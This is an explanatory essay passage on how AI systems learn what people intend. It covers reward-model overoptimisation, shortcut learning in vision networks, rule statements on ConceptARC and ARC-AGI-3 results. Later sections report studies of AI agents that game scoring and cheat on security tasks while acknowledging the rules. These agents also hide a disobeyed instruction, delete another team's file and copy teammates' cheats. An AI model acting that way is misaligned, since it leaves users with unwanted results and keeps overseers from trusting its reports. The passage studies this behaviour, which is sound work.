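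A criterion can also have effects that its author didn't want. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2 using rubrics that included rules against opening with praise for the user and against explaining why the answer was good. In its technical report, the company warns that the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous, partly because they discourage caveats. Presumably the company wanted to stop the model from flattering users and advertising its own answers, without discouraging honest doubt.

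### How the estimate fails

Learning from judgements can fail even when the reward model predicts those judgements well. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The evaluators approved, and the reward model correctly learned to predict their approval. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

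OpenAI's explanation is that the algorithm is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about which behaviour looks correct. The evaluators knew what grasping was, but they couldn't see whether the robot had done it. The first step of Geirhos and colleagues' claim concerns what a solution should be able to do, and people can know that without being able to recognise success from a video.

In other cases, the reward model itself is wrong. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced a program that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies could go on for ever. The early clips showed only a beginner's play, so a reward model could fit people's choices between them and still be wrong about skilled play. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped because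 people could judge new behaviour as it appeared.

A more general problem is over-optimisation, where raising the predicted reward lowers the true reward. A simple way to optimise is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest predicted reward. Each prediction contains some error, so with more answers to choose from, the chosen answer is more likely to be one that the reward model has overrated.

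Leo Gao and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model to stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the gold one. When they picked the best of *n* answers, the gain in gold reward followed this formula closely:

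*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far selection moves the answers from the language model's normal output. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which for the best of *n* answers is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is unrelated to the designer's skill in inverse reward design. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, we get the following.

| Answers to choose from | *d* | Gain in true reward |
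|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The predicted reward keeps rising throughout the table, so someone who looked only at the prediction would have no reason to stop at 150. Larger reward models could tolerate more optimisation. Making the model that wrote the answers larger had no noticeable effect on over-optimisation.

More comparisons improve the reward model, but recent work suggests that the benefit grows extremely slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

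√(min(log *M*, *K*))

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is a limit on the KL divergence. If *K* is the smaller of the two, further comparisons don't help. If log *M* is smaller, further optimisation doesn't help and may do harm. They therefore recommend increasing *K* in line with log *M*.

When the comparisons limit the gain, increasing *M* from a thousand to a million doubles log *M* and raises the gain by a factor of √2, or 41%. Doubling the gain would require increasing *M* from a thousand to a trillion.

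Their simplified model shows why. In it, the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve, and comparisons can at most identify the best of the answers compared. The best of 10 draws is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

Independence is a strong assumption, because it means we can't learn anything about the quality of one answer from another. A reward model is useful because it can generalise, for instance by learning that people dislike rambling answers. But the formula also fitted experiments with real reward models, which presumably do generalise. Aouad and colleagues trained three sizes of reward model on up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. As in Gao's study, a large reward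 model stood in for people, so the experiments leave out mistakes like the one about the grasping robot. A limit on *K* wouldn't necessarily prevent those mistakes, or the cheating that some current AI agents still do on their tasks.

### Intentions that form along the way

All these methods assume there is an intention to estimate. Shreya Shankar and colleagues questioned this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They built a tool that helps developers check a language model's outputs, and watched nine practitioners use it. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out many of them by grading. They added some criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of mistakes, and reinterpreted others to suit what the model tended to produce. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift, and concluded that people can't fully settle some criteria before they see outputs.

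Nine people is a small sample, but other research on how people work suggests the same thing. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* that people keep revising their intentions as they write, design or solve problems. Someone who asks a language model to "write a toast for Taylor" may not have decided how long or funny it should be. Seeing a draft helps them decide, but it may also influence the decision, because people tend to fixate on the first examples they see.

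Someone who hasn't mentioned a detail may have a definite preference, no preference, or a preference that hasn't formed yet. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI and found systems designed for each of these situations.

| Type of gap | What the user wants | Example | A common response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underconstrained | Any reasonable choice will do | How loud to make a sound in a virtual scene | Choose a default that the user can edit |
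| Underexpressed | Something definite, which the user hasn't conveyed | What counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" | Ask for examples, or suggest a reading for the user to correct |
| Indeterminate | Nothing definite yet, though the user won't accept just anything | What a designer is after in early sketches | Offer several options |

The parent who recognises mischief but can't define it has tacit knowledge, like the participants in the grammar experiments. The designer is more like Hart's council before it has considered the electric toy car. Asking "Which of these do you prefer?" therefore reveals a view the parent already holds, but it may help the designer form one.

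Ram and colleagues found that a large share of the papers they reviewed involved underconstrained or indeterminate gaps. We can't infer from this how often people's intentions are unformed in general, because they reviewed only open-ended tasks such as writing and design, and they classified what each system's design assumed, not what its users had in mind.

When an intention is indeterminate, the options offered affect the result. A designer shown different sketches may end up wanting something different. Ram and colleagues also warn that people can come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea, and few systems record who contributed what. A person's approval of the result is therefore weak evidence that the system worked out what they wanted, because the system may have led them to want what it produced.

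A change of mind also causes problems for the methods. The Bradley–Terry formula has a single *r* for all of a person's choices. If their standards change halfway through, the fitted reward will be a compromise between the old and new standards that the person may never have held. Gulwani's prototype might flag the first example that reflects the new standard as a typing error. Developers could ask people to review their earlier judgements, but people might then change their minds again.

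## How can a test tell the intended rule from a shortcut?

A program can score well on a test without following the rule its makers intended. Researchers who study animals have long had the same problem. In the early 1990s, the Oxford psychologist Nicholas Rawlins described rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by slight differences in the colour of its walls, which was surprising because rats have very poor colour vision. After a long investigation, the researchers found that the rats were smelling the paint. Once they controlled for smell, the rats could no longer tell the colours apart. Geirhos and colleagues heard this story from Rawlins in person and cite no published experiment.

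They also describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the picture, and some hospitals had higher rates of pneumonia than others. Suppose 80% of one hospital's scans show pneumonia and 10% of another's, and each hospital supplies half of the test scans. A program that labels every scan from the first hospital "pneumonia" and every scan from the second "healthy" is right 85% of the time, without using any information about the patients' lungs.

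Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. The rats performed well but weren't competent at seeing colours. The reverse happens when a child understands a sum but writes the answer illegibly.

In 1903 the psychologist Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one would do. Geirhos and colleagues similarly suggest not crediting a machine-learning program with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its results. This is sensible advice about what to assume before testing, but we still need a test to find out which explanation is right.

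### Taking a cue away

Testers can remove the suspected shortcut, as experimenters did with smell when they tested the rats. If the score drops sharply, the solver was relying on that cue. If the score stays about the same, the solver doesn't need the cue, though it may be using another shortcut.

Testers can also remove the information that the intended solution needs and check whether the score drops. Geirhos and colleagues mention programs that could answer questions about a film without receiving the film. This shows that the questions contain clues to some of the answers, but not that a program with access to the film would ignore it.

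Removing a cue usually changes other things too. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether image networks recognise objects by shape or surface texture. When they replaced photographs with black silhouettes or line drawings, the networks did much worse than people. The networks may have needed texture, or they might have done badly on any picture that looked so different from the photographs they were trained on.

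### A cat with an elephant's skin

The researchers therefore set the two cues against each other. They used a program that redraws one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories. The score, now called shape bias, leaves out answers that match neither cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

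People's shape bias was 95.9%, while that of four standard networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" as the most probable label for the cat with elephant skin.

The team then trained the same kind of network on photographs redrawn in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. Its shape bias rose to 81%, which showed that the network's design didn't fix its preference for texture. Texture was good enough for identifying objects in ordinary photographs, so training on them did little to make the network learn anything else.

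Later researchers found several problems with the test. The borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of it to detect. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as retraining on redrawn photographs did. The test may also have nudged people towards shape, because the buttons they clicked showed a small silhouette of each category.

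The score also doesn't show how often a network recognises anything. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that gives the shape answer for 8% of images and the texture answer for 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that gives them for 80% and 20%. Many of the images are hard for people too. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name the textures, their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

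### Is it texture after all?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) went back to removing cues, using methods that keep more of the original photograph. They smoothed away fine texture, or cut the picture into squares and shuffled them. Shuffling 9 large squares destroys the overall shape, while shuffling 36 small ones also breaks up parts such as a wheel or an ear. The table shows what share of their original accuracy people and three networks kept.

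| | Texture smoothed | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 95% | 96% | 76% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the small squares than from the smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on the shapes of small parts, and that the 2018 test made this look like a preference for texture.

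The two results may be less contradictory than they look, because the tests measure different things. Suppose a network can recognise a cat by either its fur or its outline. Smoothing away the fur tests how much the network needs that cue, and accuracy will drop little because the outline is still there. The same network could still classify by skin every time when shown a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, since this test measures which cue determines the answer when the two conflict.

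In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) still argues that convolutional networks prefer texture. Kayyam trained small networks to separate striped squares from dotted circles, which they could do by shape or texture alone, then swapped the textures. The networks classified the swapped images by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the two kinds of test agreed here. Kayyam attributes the preference to convolution working on small patches of an image. But networks without convolution also did better with texture alone, and the 2018 retraining changed the preference without changing the network's design, so convolution is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

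### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

Many newer models lean more towards shape, though the results depend on the model and the test. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested vision-language models from 2023 and 2024 on the 2018 images. When these models chose from a list of categories, their shape bias was between 53% and 74%, well above ResNet-50's but still far below people's. On a cleaner set of images, Kim and colleagues found that OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of image model trained on very large collections, were biased towards shape, while the older ResNet-50 showed almost no bias either way.

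*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image networks can still favour texture on small images, and that adding language to the training made them rely more on shape.

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) got close to the human score by imitating how eyesight develops. They trained their networks first on blurred pictures with little colour or contrast, then on gradually clearer ones. One version reached a shape bias of 90%, compared with 34% after standard training on the same pictures.

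Lu and colleagues then tried a different test of shape recognition, in which the parts of a natural scene together form a hidden figure. Their best network identified the figure 36% of the time, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 15% for GPT-4o. A network trained on redrawn pictures, like the one from 2018, identified it only 14% of the time, although such networks have a high shape bias. A network can therefore score high on the one test that measures shape bias without being good at recognising shapes.

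Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested newer models on seven other conflicts. In one, the name of a different object was written across the picture. People chose the pictured object over the written name 67.5% of the time, compared with 93.4% for Gemma-4-12B and 56.7% for InternVL3.5-8B. In another, the coarse outlines came from one picture and the fine detail from a second. People chose the picture that supplied the outlines 79.5% of the time, compared with 44.1% for Gemma-4-12B. The models showed no common pattern, and even different sizes of the same model could favor opposite cues.

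### Asking for the rule

A language model, unlike a rat, can put a rule into words. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses this ability with ConceptARC, a collection of 480 coloured-grid puzzles like those in Ahn and colleagues' study. ConceptARC has 30 puzzles for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". Its designers meant the puzzles to be easy for people.

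The researchers tested three models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to give both the finished grid and the rule behind it. In the text version, a grid was a table of numbers, with each number from 0 to 9 standing for a colour. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into three groups:

1. Intended rules captured the idea that the puzzle's designers had in mind.
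2. Unintended rules fitted all the example grids but used some other pattern.
3. Incorrect rules didn't fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. One person wrote exactly that rule, and Claude wrote it in slightly different words. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This fitted the examples only because of how the colours happened to be numbered, and it gave the wrong answer on the new grid. The rule from o3, to remove all the smallest objects, didn't fit the examples.

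An unintended rule can also give the right answer. Another puzzle asks for the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least common colour numbers and take the second smallest, which happened to be the right colour.

The table shows the results for the text version, with the models allowed to write and run Python code. The last four columns divide each solver's correct answers by the rule given with each answer.

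| Solver | Puzzles solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 solved slightly more of the puzzles than people did, but about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. It solved 75.6% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for only about 57%, even counting those it answered incorrectly. Using its score to measure how often it grasped the intended idea would therefore give an overestimate.

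When the models received the puzzles as images, by contrast, they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. The best score, again from o3, fell to 29.2%, but o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. Gemini stated it for 23.5% and solved 5.8%, and Claude stated it for 14.4% and solved 6.9%. The models often misread the pictures, for example by getting the grid size wrong or placing an object slightly off. In nearly half of the cases where o3 stated the intended rule, it still produced the wrong grid.

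### How far to trust the comparison

The people in this study saw coloured pictures, so they couldn't have used the order of the colour numbers. A fairer comparison would give people the tables of numbers too. A solver who sees only numbers might reasonably suspect that their order matters.

The 7% figure for people is also uncertain. The data came from an earlier study that kept rules only for correct answers, and the researchers couldn't classify almost a fifth of those rules. If we leave out the unclassified rules, people's share of unintended and incorrect rules rises to about 9%. If all of the unclassified rules were unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%. That is unlikely, since many were probably badly written or missing, but the true gap could be a good deal smaller than the reported one.

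A model's stated rule may not be the one that produced its answer. The shoppers who chose between identical stockings gave sincere reasons that left out the effect of position, and a model's account could be just as incomplete. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid matched the rule that came with it. In the text version, it did for 98% of o3's answers and more than 92% of the other models'. This rules out explanations unrelated to the answer, but several rules can produce the same grid, so a match doesn't prove that the model used the rule it gave.

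A model may not have one settled rule for a puzzle. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the puzzles, its rule fell into the same group all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. The overall proportions barely changed between runs, so the percentages in the table are more reliable than any single example.

Stronger models have appeared since, and the study didn't examine their rules. Beger and colleagues ran a small removal test on the later GPT-5.2, using the original ARC puzzles. They replaced the ten colour numbers with symbols such as "!" and "&", which have no obvious order. In two runs, its scores fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. GPT-5.2 may have been using the order of the numbers, or may just have had more practice with puzzles in the usual format. Either way, the ordinary score overstates how well it can find such rules when the puzzles are in an unfamiliar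 format.

### What the tester already has to know

As with the stars and moons, a tester has to decide what the solver should have done. This was easy with the rats, because everyone agrees that smelling paint isn't seeing colour. It is less clear for the cat with elephant skin. The 2018 instructions told people there were no right or wrong answers, so their 95.9% shows how people classify the pictures. To call a network's "elephant" a mistake, we have to assume that the network was meant to classify pictures as people do.

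Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures relied more on texture than networks trained on everyday photographs, and that networks for medical images relied more on colour. A ploughed field has no characteristic outline, so texture may be what the user wants the network to detect rather than a shortcut.

ConceptARC's designers had written down the intended rule for each puzzle, so Beger and colleagues didn't have to guess it. They still had to judge whether a model's sentence expressed the same idea. Four of them independently classified 192 rules, and pairs agreed on about 85% of the rules on average.

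The tests are circular in one respect, because we build them using the same intuition that we couldn't write down. But writing a test takes much less of that intuition than writing a formal rule. The tester only has to know the right answers to some well-chosen cases, and can avoid doubtful ones. Sometimes the answers can come from a source other than the tester's intuition. The new hospitals' diagnoses could show that the pneumonia program was failing, and the tester only had to decide that a pneumonia detector should work in more than one hospital.

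A bigger weakness is that testers can look only for shortcuts they have thought of. Experimenters misread the rats' behaviour until somebody suspected the paint. In one ConceptARC puzzle about overlapping shapes, the solver has to find the shape at the bottom of the pile. Claude instead chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which works when the other shapes hide much of the bottom one. That rule fitted the examples and would have given the right answer on all three of the designers' test grids. The researchers discovered the shortcut only because they had asked Claude to state its rule.

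Having seen the rule, they could easily make a new grid to expose it, with a solid shape at the bottom and a sparse one on top, and everyone would agree on the answer. Similarly, a tester who suspects that an essay-marking program rewards length could write a short, brilliant essay to find out. But if two experienced examiners disagree about whether the essay is brilliant, the tester has no agreed mark to compare with the program's.

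## Do current AI models grasp what was intended, and do they act on it?

The network that sorted stars and moons by location had no information showing that people cared about shape, but language models have learned from a huge amount of writing about what people want. When a language model takes a shortcut, it may have misunderstood the task, or understood it and done something else anyway. A clearer request would help in the first case but might make no difference in the second.

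### Games without instructions

Some of the best recent evidence about understanding comes from games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games whose rules and goals players must work out for themselves. Players see a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nothing moves until they act. When they meet the winning condition, the next level begins. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

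The games' designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The games rely only on core knowledge, such as the expectation that objects persist and can collide. AI models get the same information as people, and the models' instructions begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

The AI's score on each level depends on how many actions it takes to finish, compared with a typical successful person. If the person takes *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the score is (*h*/*a*)², with a small bonus for beating the person. An AI that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A low total can therefore mean either that a model solved many levels slowly or that it solved hardly any.

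In March 2026 the best model on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how the testers connected it to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two set-ups. In the standard one, every company's model uses the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that the model's provider designed for it. There, Astra keeps its internal reasoning between turns, and the system condenses long histories.

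| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The same model played in both set-ups, so the standard scores can't mean the games were too hard for it to understand. More likely, it kept losing track of what it had already worked out. Memory may also explain part of the very low scores in March. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game when researchers gave it a purpose-built system for managing its history, but it scored 0% on another game with or without that system.

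With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is a demanding comparison because the median includes only people who finished the level, and many didn't. When the foundation says that people can solve every game, it means that at least two people solved each one. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, results for the 25 public games range from all ten players finishing one game to only two of 14 finishing another. Overall, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Astra's scores come from private games, which the foundation made harder.

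Astra could also write down much of what it had inferred, unlike the people in the artificial grammar experiments. It noted its plans in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote small programs that modelled a game's moving guards and compared the programs' predictions with what happened on the screen.

### What the games leave out

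ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. It points out that the games have closed-ended goals and are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Each game is a computer program, so its winning condition is already an exact rule, and there are no cases like the canoe, where people disagree about the answer. The game also confirms a correct guess by starting the next level, whereas someone who asks for a wedding toast may not be sure what they want even after reading a draft.

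Players still need good expectations about what a goal might be, because a grid of this size allows too many possible winning conditions to test one by one. Astra must have found the designers' kind of goal plausible fairly early, much as people in the number game thought of "powers of two" before stranger rules. A model that relied on an unintended rule, like some that earlier models gave for ConceptARC, would probably have got stuck on later levels or wasted many actions.

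Practice on similar games may have helped Astra. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved puzzles from the previous version of the test, it called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt didn't mention them, so the model had almost certainly seen similar puzzles in training. A developer could also train a model on thousands of games that resemble the new ones. The foundation tried to limit this by keeping the scored games private and making them unlike the public ones. Even if Astra had practised on similar games, it would still have had to work out each new goal.

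### Requests that leave things out

Ordinary requests are harder to study than games, because the user decides what counts as success. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang et al., 2025) examined what happens when developers leave requirements out of their instructions to a language model. The models still met about 41% of the missing requirements. But when the researchers changed the model or the wording, results were about twice as likely to get worse if the instructions had left the requirement out. Listing every requirement didn't reliably solve the problem, because the models had trouble following long lists and some requirements conflicted.

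Newer models probably guess more of what people leave out. They still can't reliably guess a preference that differs from user to user, such as which of the two ways to remove duplicates someone wants, so a sensible assistant would ask. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) tested whether models ask when details are missing. They rewrote real software bug reports to leave out important details, and let the models question a simulated user who had the full report. The models were poor at telling complete reports from incomplete ones, and they rarely asked anything unless the researchers encouraged them to. When they did ask, they often got what they needed, and their results improved by up to 74%.

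These models could use an answer well, but often didn't detect that they needed one. This is a failure to grasp what was intended, but it differs from getting the user's preference wrong. A model that detected the missing information could have left the decision to the user.

For everyday use of more recent models, the evidence is much weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints from public posts about AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. A language model sorted the complaints into overlapping categories. The largest was overeagerness, at 43%, while only 6% involved reward hacking, or exploiting the way a task is scored. About four in five complaints described little or no lasting damage. Nobody has verified the complaints, and we don't know how many tasks went well, so we can't calculate a failure rate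 from them.

If overeagerness mostly means doing more than the user asked, these complaints are about agents breaking the unspoken condition to leave everything else alone. The password-locking program broke the same condition. We can't tell from a complaint whether the agent misjudged what the user would mind or judged it correctly but gave it too little weight.

### When models know better

In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported cases in which models exploited a task's scoring and, when asked, said that this wasn't what the user wanted. Explaining the task better would probably not have helped in these cases, because the models could already tell what the user meant.

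Later results are more mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models security exercises in which they have to find a hidden piece of text without breaking certain rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside the task's scope or doing something the rules forbid. Every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they said the action was allowed, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding. But in other cases a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then went ahead.

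One way to separate these explanations is to state the rule and see how much cheating remains. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on the same 23 security tasks with three different prompts. When the prompt didn't mention cheating, the models cheated 33.0% of the time. They passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so the pass rate made them look much more capable than they were. The cheating rate fell to 8.5% with prompts that forbade cheating, the strictest of which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

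About three quarters of the cheating therefore stopped. Some of it may have happened because models didn't realise that, for example, looking up a published solution was against the rules. The threat could also have deterred models that already knew. Neither explanation accounts for the remaining 8.5%, and four models cheated more when told not to.

Agents can act against what was intended even when the task is simple. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* describes a student experiment that used a simple sorting task, where the intention was very clear. When the researchers made the task impossible, agents often found a way to pass the tests without completing it, even where the instructions prohibited this, and they often acknowledged that they were being dishonest. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports a similar case from a later METR study, in which an agent ignored an instruction to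 use particular software and then tried to hide that it had done so. METR's researchers didn't think there was reason for alarm yet.

Training can cause a model to act against an intention it understands, because reinforcement learning can reward unintended solutions, as the US standards agency NIST warns. Sometimes the result is a habit rather than cheating. For a long time, ChatGPT tended to rhyme even when users asked for an unrhymed poem, although it could correctly point out which words rhymed. An older, less capable model that hadn't learned from human feedback could easily write unrhymed poems. Presumably people had preferred rhyming poems often enough during training for rhyme to become a habit.

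### Large differences between models

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and averages each model's results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures for models across the range.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
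|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table may not mean much, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance.

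It also seems too large for understanding alone to explain. Gemini 3.8 Flash is surely better at working out what people want than the models of a few years earlier, and it still cheated in most runs. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal. This suggests that developers can reduce cheating without waiting for more capable models.

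Some of what counts as cheating in these tests may still be misunderstanding. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent may not have checked whether anyone needed the file, or it may have known and put freeing space first.

The rates also depend on the test. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, which compared models from 2024 and 2025, found them quite sensitive to small changes in wording. A model might also behave better when a task looks like a test. So Astra's 0.8% is good evidence that it cheats less than most other models, but its rate in everyday use could be higher or lower.

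### Cheating that spreads

Developers increasingly have agents work in teams, where a model that rarely cheats alone may cheat more often. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that seldom cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

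These agents might have been trying to work out what the person in charge wanted. If the examples they saw included a cheat that somebody had accepted, they could reasonably think that the person didn't mind. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which could easily sound like permission to cheat, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy.

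But most of the agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected, which they should not have done if they were only inferring what was acceptable. In a version where an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

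Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see only its neighbours' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In a real case in July 2026, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a test's automatic scorer. A low cheating rate for a single agent may therefore be a poor guide to how a large group will behave.

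### A wish and a burning building

People argued about the difference between understanding an intention and acting on it long before models could do either. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a scenario in which your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you can't reach her. Your device, an Outcome Pump, makes any outcome you specify more likely, but it has no information about why you want it. You ask for her to be far from the centre of the building. The building explodes and throws her body a long way, which satisfies your request.

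You could add that she must be alive, but then she might survive with terrible burns. You could rule out burns, but you would also have to rule out every other injury, and harm to the neighbours. Each condition is easy to state once you have thought of it. Yudkowsky argues that the full list would have to include everything you would use to judge the result, and that these criteria don't reduce to one simple value such as happiness.

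Yudkowsky claims that a list of all the judgements you would make would be long, which is a weaker claim than "impossible to formalise" and easier to defend. A brain is finite, so some finite description would cover them all. He also allows for a genie to which you could safely say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for". That very short wish works only because the genie already has your standards.

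In its 2017 technical agenda, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, made an argument very close to the one in Geirhos and colleagues' paper. MIRI called writing out people's full intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". It compared this to recognising cats in pictures, where nobody can program the rule directly but a system can learn it.

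### Barnett's challenge

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 should have changed MIRI's mind about part of the problem. The argument depends on separating three things an AI might do:

- It might understand what people value, without necessarily telling anyone.
- It might give people usable judgements about which outcomes are good or bad.
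- It might care about bringing the good outcomes about.

Barnett accepts that MIRI always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and that GPT-4 might not care about them. His claim is about getting usable judgements from AI, which MIRI had treated as a separate hard problem. Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called this a fairly realistic picture of AI.

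When people described an outcome to GPT-4, it usually gave a sensible answer about whether the outcome was good. Unlike the broom, it also generally did what users meant when their words were incomplete. Barnett concluded that GPT-4 was on the way to an adequate solution, meaning one about as good as an ordinary person's judgement. A perfect moral theory would be too high a standard, since the essay about wishes requires only the judgements you would make yourself.

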